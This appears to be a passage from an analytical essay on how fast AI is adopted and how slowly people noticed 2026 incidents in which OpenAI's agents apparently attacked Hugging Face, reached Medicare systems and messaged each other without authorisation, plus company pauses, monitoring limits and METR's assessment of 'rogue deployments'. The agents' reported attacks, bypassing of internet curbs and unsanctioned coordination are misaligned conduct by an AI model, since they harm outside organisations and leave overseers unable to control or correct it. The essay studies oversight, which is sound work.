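The Census figures could also miss a good deal of change, because a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed most of its programming to agents. Firms that already use AI could use it ten times as much without raising the total. Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank.

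Consumers have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, often for free, without getting a regulator's approval or redesigning anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies fast adoption under those conditions, so these numbers are consistent with it.

They had also warned against measuring adoption by counting users. Most people can become familiar with a technology long before they use it for much of their work. Their essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

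AI companies are the most important exception to slow adoption. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The company didn't have to buy the model or wait for a regulator, its staff knew the tools well, and much of the work was already in code. Slow adoption by law firms and hospitals therefore doesn't imply slow adoption at AI companies, where it would do the most to widen the capability gap.

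### Systems that do not need customers

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong and one of several replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the view's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong. A commenter pointed out that the essay largely repeats an earlier reply by the writer Scott Alexander, and its author agreed that the two overlap a great deal.

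A better objection is that adoption limits only what AI does through customers and institutions. A hospital may spend five years deciding whether to use an AI system for diagnosis, but an AI agent with internet access and a flaw to exploit could attack the hospital's network tonight. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without the company adopting them first.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such worries that defenders can use AI too, and that good security protects against attackers of every kind. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but defence, unlike attack, depends on adoption. Someone has to install each patch, and a hospital may first have to check that it won't break other software. In Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could patch them, so a slow organisation would have remained exposed to known flaws.

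An AI agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers can copy its data, but it would still need people for most physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for medicine and manufacturing but weak for work done entirely on a computer.

### How long it took people to notice

When an agent acts directly, the people responsible can intervene only after they notice. Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long this takes.

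OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The other incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agents gained access in June, OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government found out in September.

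In the Hugging Face case, unauthorised communication between agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. Nobody understood its broader significance until a security alert in July led to a wider investigation.

| Incident | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | End of the attack | Victim's public disclosure | 3 days |
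| Hugging Face | Start of the attack | OpenAI identifies its own agents | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | First visible messages between agents | OpenAI understands their significance | 1 to 3 months |
| Medicare | Access | OpenAI becomes aware | 32 to 91 days |
| Medicare | Access | Government hears of it | 63 to 121 days |

The ranges cover the earliest and latest possible dates within the months given.

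These delays are long given how fast the agents work. In nine days, a model that writes at 26 times speaking pace can produce as much text as a person could speak in 234 days without a break. OpenAI identified the source of the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended.

The figures combine the delays in seeing a warning sign, recognising what it means, finding the source and deciding what to do. Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before announcing it publicly, so it took at most three days to notice after the attack ended. The Medicare dates also include up to two months between when OpenAI learned of the access and when the government heard about it. Faster detection would not have shortened that delay, which depended on reporting.

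Understanding was the slow step for the earlier messages. If a company takes 40 days to recognise a problem, two days to trace it and an hour to shut the agents down, a faster shutdown saves at most an hour. Halving the recognition time saves 20 days.

OpenAI reacted much faster when it was looking for a particular result. Its staff tested Astra's cyber abilities over a few days in August, concluded one night that they couldn't rule out the critical level, and told the public the next day. They had already chosen the tests and the threshold, so they knew what a worrying score would mean. Nobody had agreed in advance what to do about agents that began exchanging messages in May.

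Long delays don't show that the agents were unusually intelligent. A simple program can run for months on a computer that nobody watches. Human attackers also go unnoticed for long periods, with a median of 11 days according to the security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* report. OpenAI's nine-day delay is close to that, but Mandiant measured how long victims took to learn of an intrusion, while OpenAI was trying to find out who had caused one. The messages between agents had been visible from the start, so the delay in understanding them doesn't show that the agents were exceptionally good at hiding. The attack itself is better evidence of their abilities, since they divided up the work without instructions.

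Two cases can't establish a typical reaction time either. People can measure a delay only for incidents they eventually discover, so the incidents that stayed hidden longest may be missing.

Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay. OpenAI describes monitoring for Astra that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and a program of this kind can react within seconds, without waiting for a person. Even a prompt human response gives an agent much more time to act. If someone needs half an hour to respond to an alarm, an agent that writes 94 tokens a second can produce about 127,000 words in the meantime, which would take a person about 13 hours to read aloud. But a monitor reacts quickly only to behaviour it can detect, and if it stops too much harmless work, staff may loosen it or learn to ignore its warnings.

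### What the companies stopped

Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their own work, which is evidence that people can still control the pace. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. The company said meeting its new security standards had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research.

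More pauses followed. The table is based on Axios' August reports, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and OpenAI's statements.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal activities that missed stricter security requirements | Until they met the requirements |
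| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

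None of these pauses stopped all development. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic finished training one new model in August or September and another in September or October, so its pauses can't have covered all training. The wording of OpenAI's September announcement didn't rule out work on less capable models or uses that involved no tools.

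Short pauses also have little effect on a year's progress. If a company developing models at 1.9 times its earlier pace stops all work for two weeks, it still makes about 1.83 times as much progress over the year as it did before. The pauses of 2026 stopped only part of the work, although some lasted longer than two weeks. They probably did more to give staff time to repair safeguards than to slow the arrival of better models.

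When a pause starts matters as well as how long it lasts. OpenAI's July and September pauses came after agents had done something they should not have. Such a pause can't start until someone discovers the problem, so slow detection delays it. OpenAI's August decision to slow Astra's development is more encouraging because it followed a test result.

A pause also works only if the developer can find and stop every copy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. The pauses therefore show only that developers could halt the work they knew about in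 2026, not that they could stop any system they built.

### Calls to slow down since September

On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow their work so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

The War on the Rocks essay warns that such appeals could become "performative restraint", in which companies announce safeguards but keep control of how development proceeds. It notes that development continued after an open letter in March 2023 asked for a public pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2026 the companies did stop some work, and the essay grants that voluntary measures had some value. OpenAI discovered the agents' behaviour through its own evaluations and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. But they came in only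 after OpenAI had detected the incident, and they relied largely on data that OpenAI chose to provide.

Developments since then do not suggest a general halt. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, and on 26 October it announced the Yang–Mills proof. The model may have done this work before OpenAI's September pause, so the announcements don't establish that the pause had ended. By early November, Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon.

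METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace appeared less than eight weeks after Amodei's appeal, and some commentators called the company's position contradictory. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish replied that the assessment had begun well before the appeal and showed why outside evaluators were useful. METR's estimate covers the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after 12 September. Anthropic's promised report on its own progress could answer that question if it gives monthly figures.
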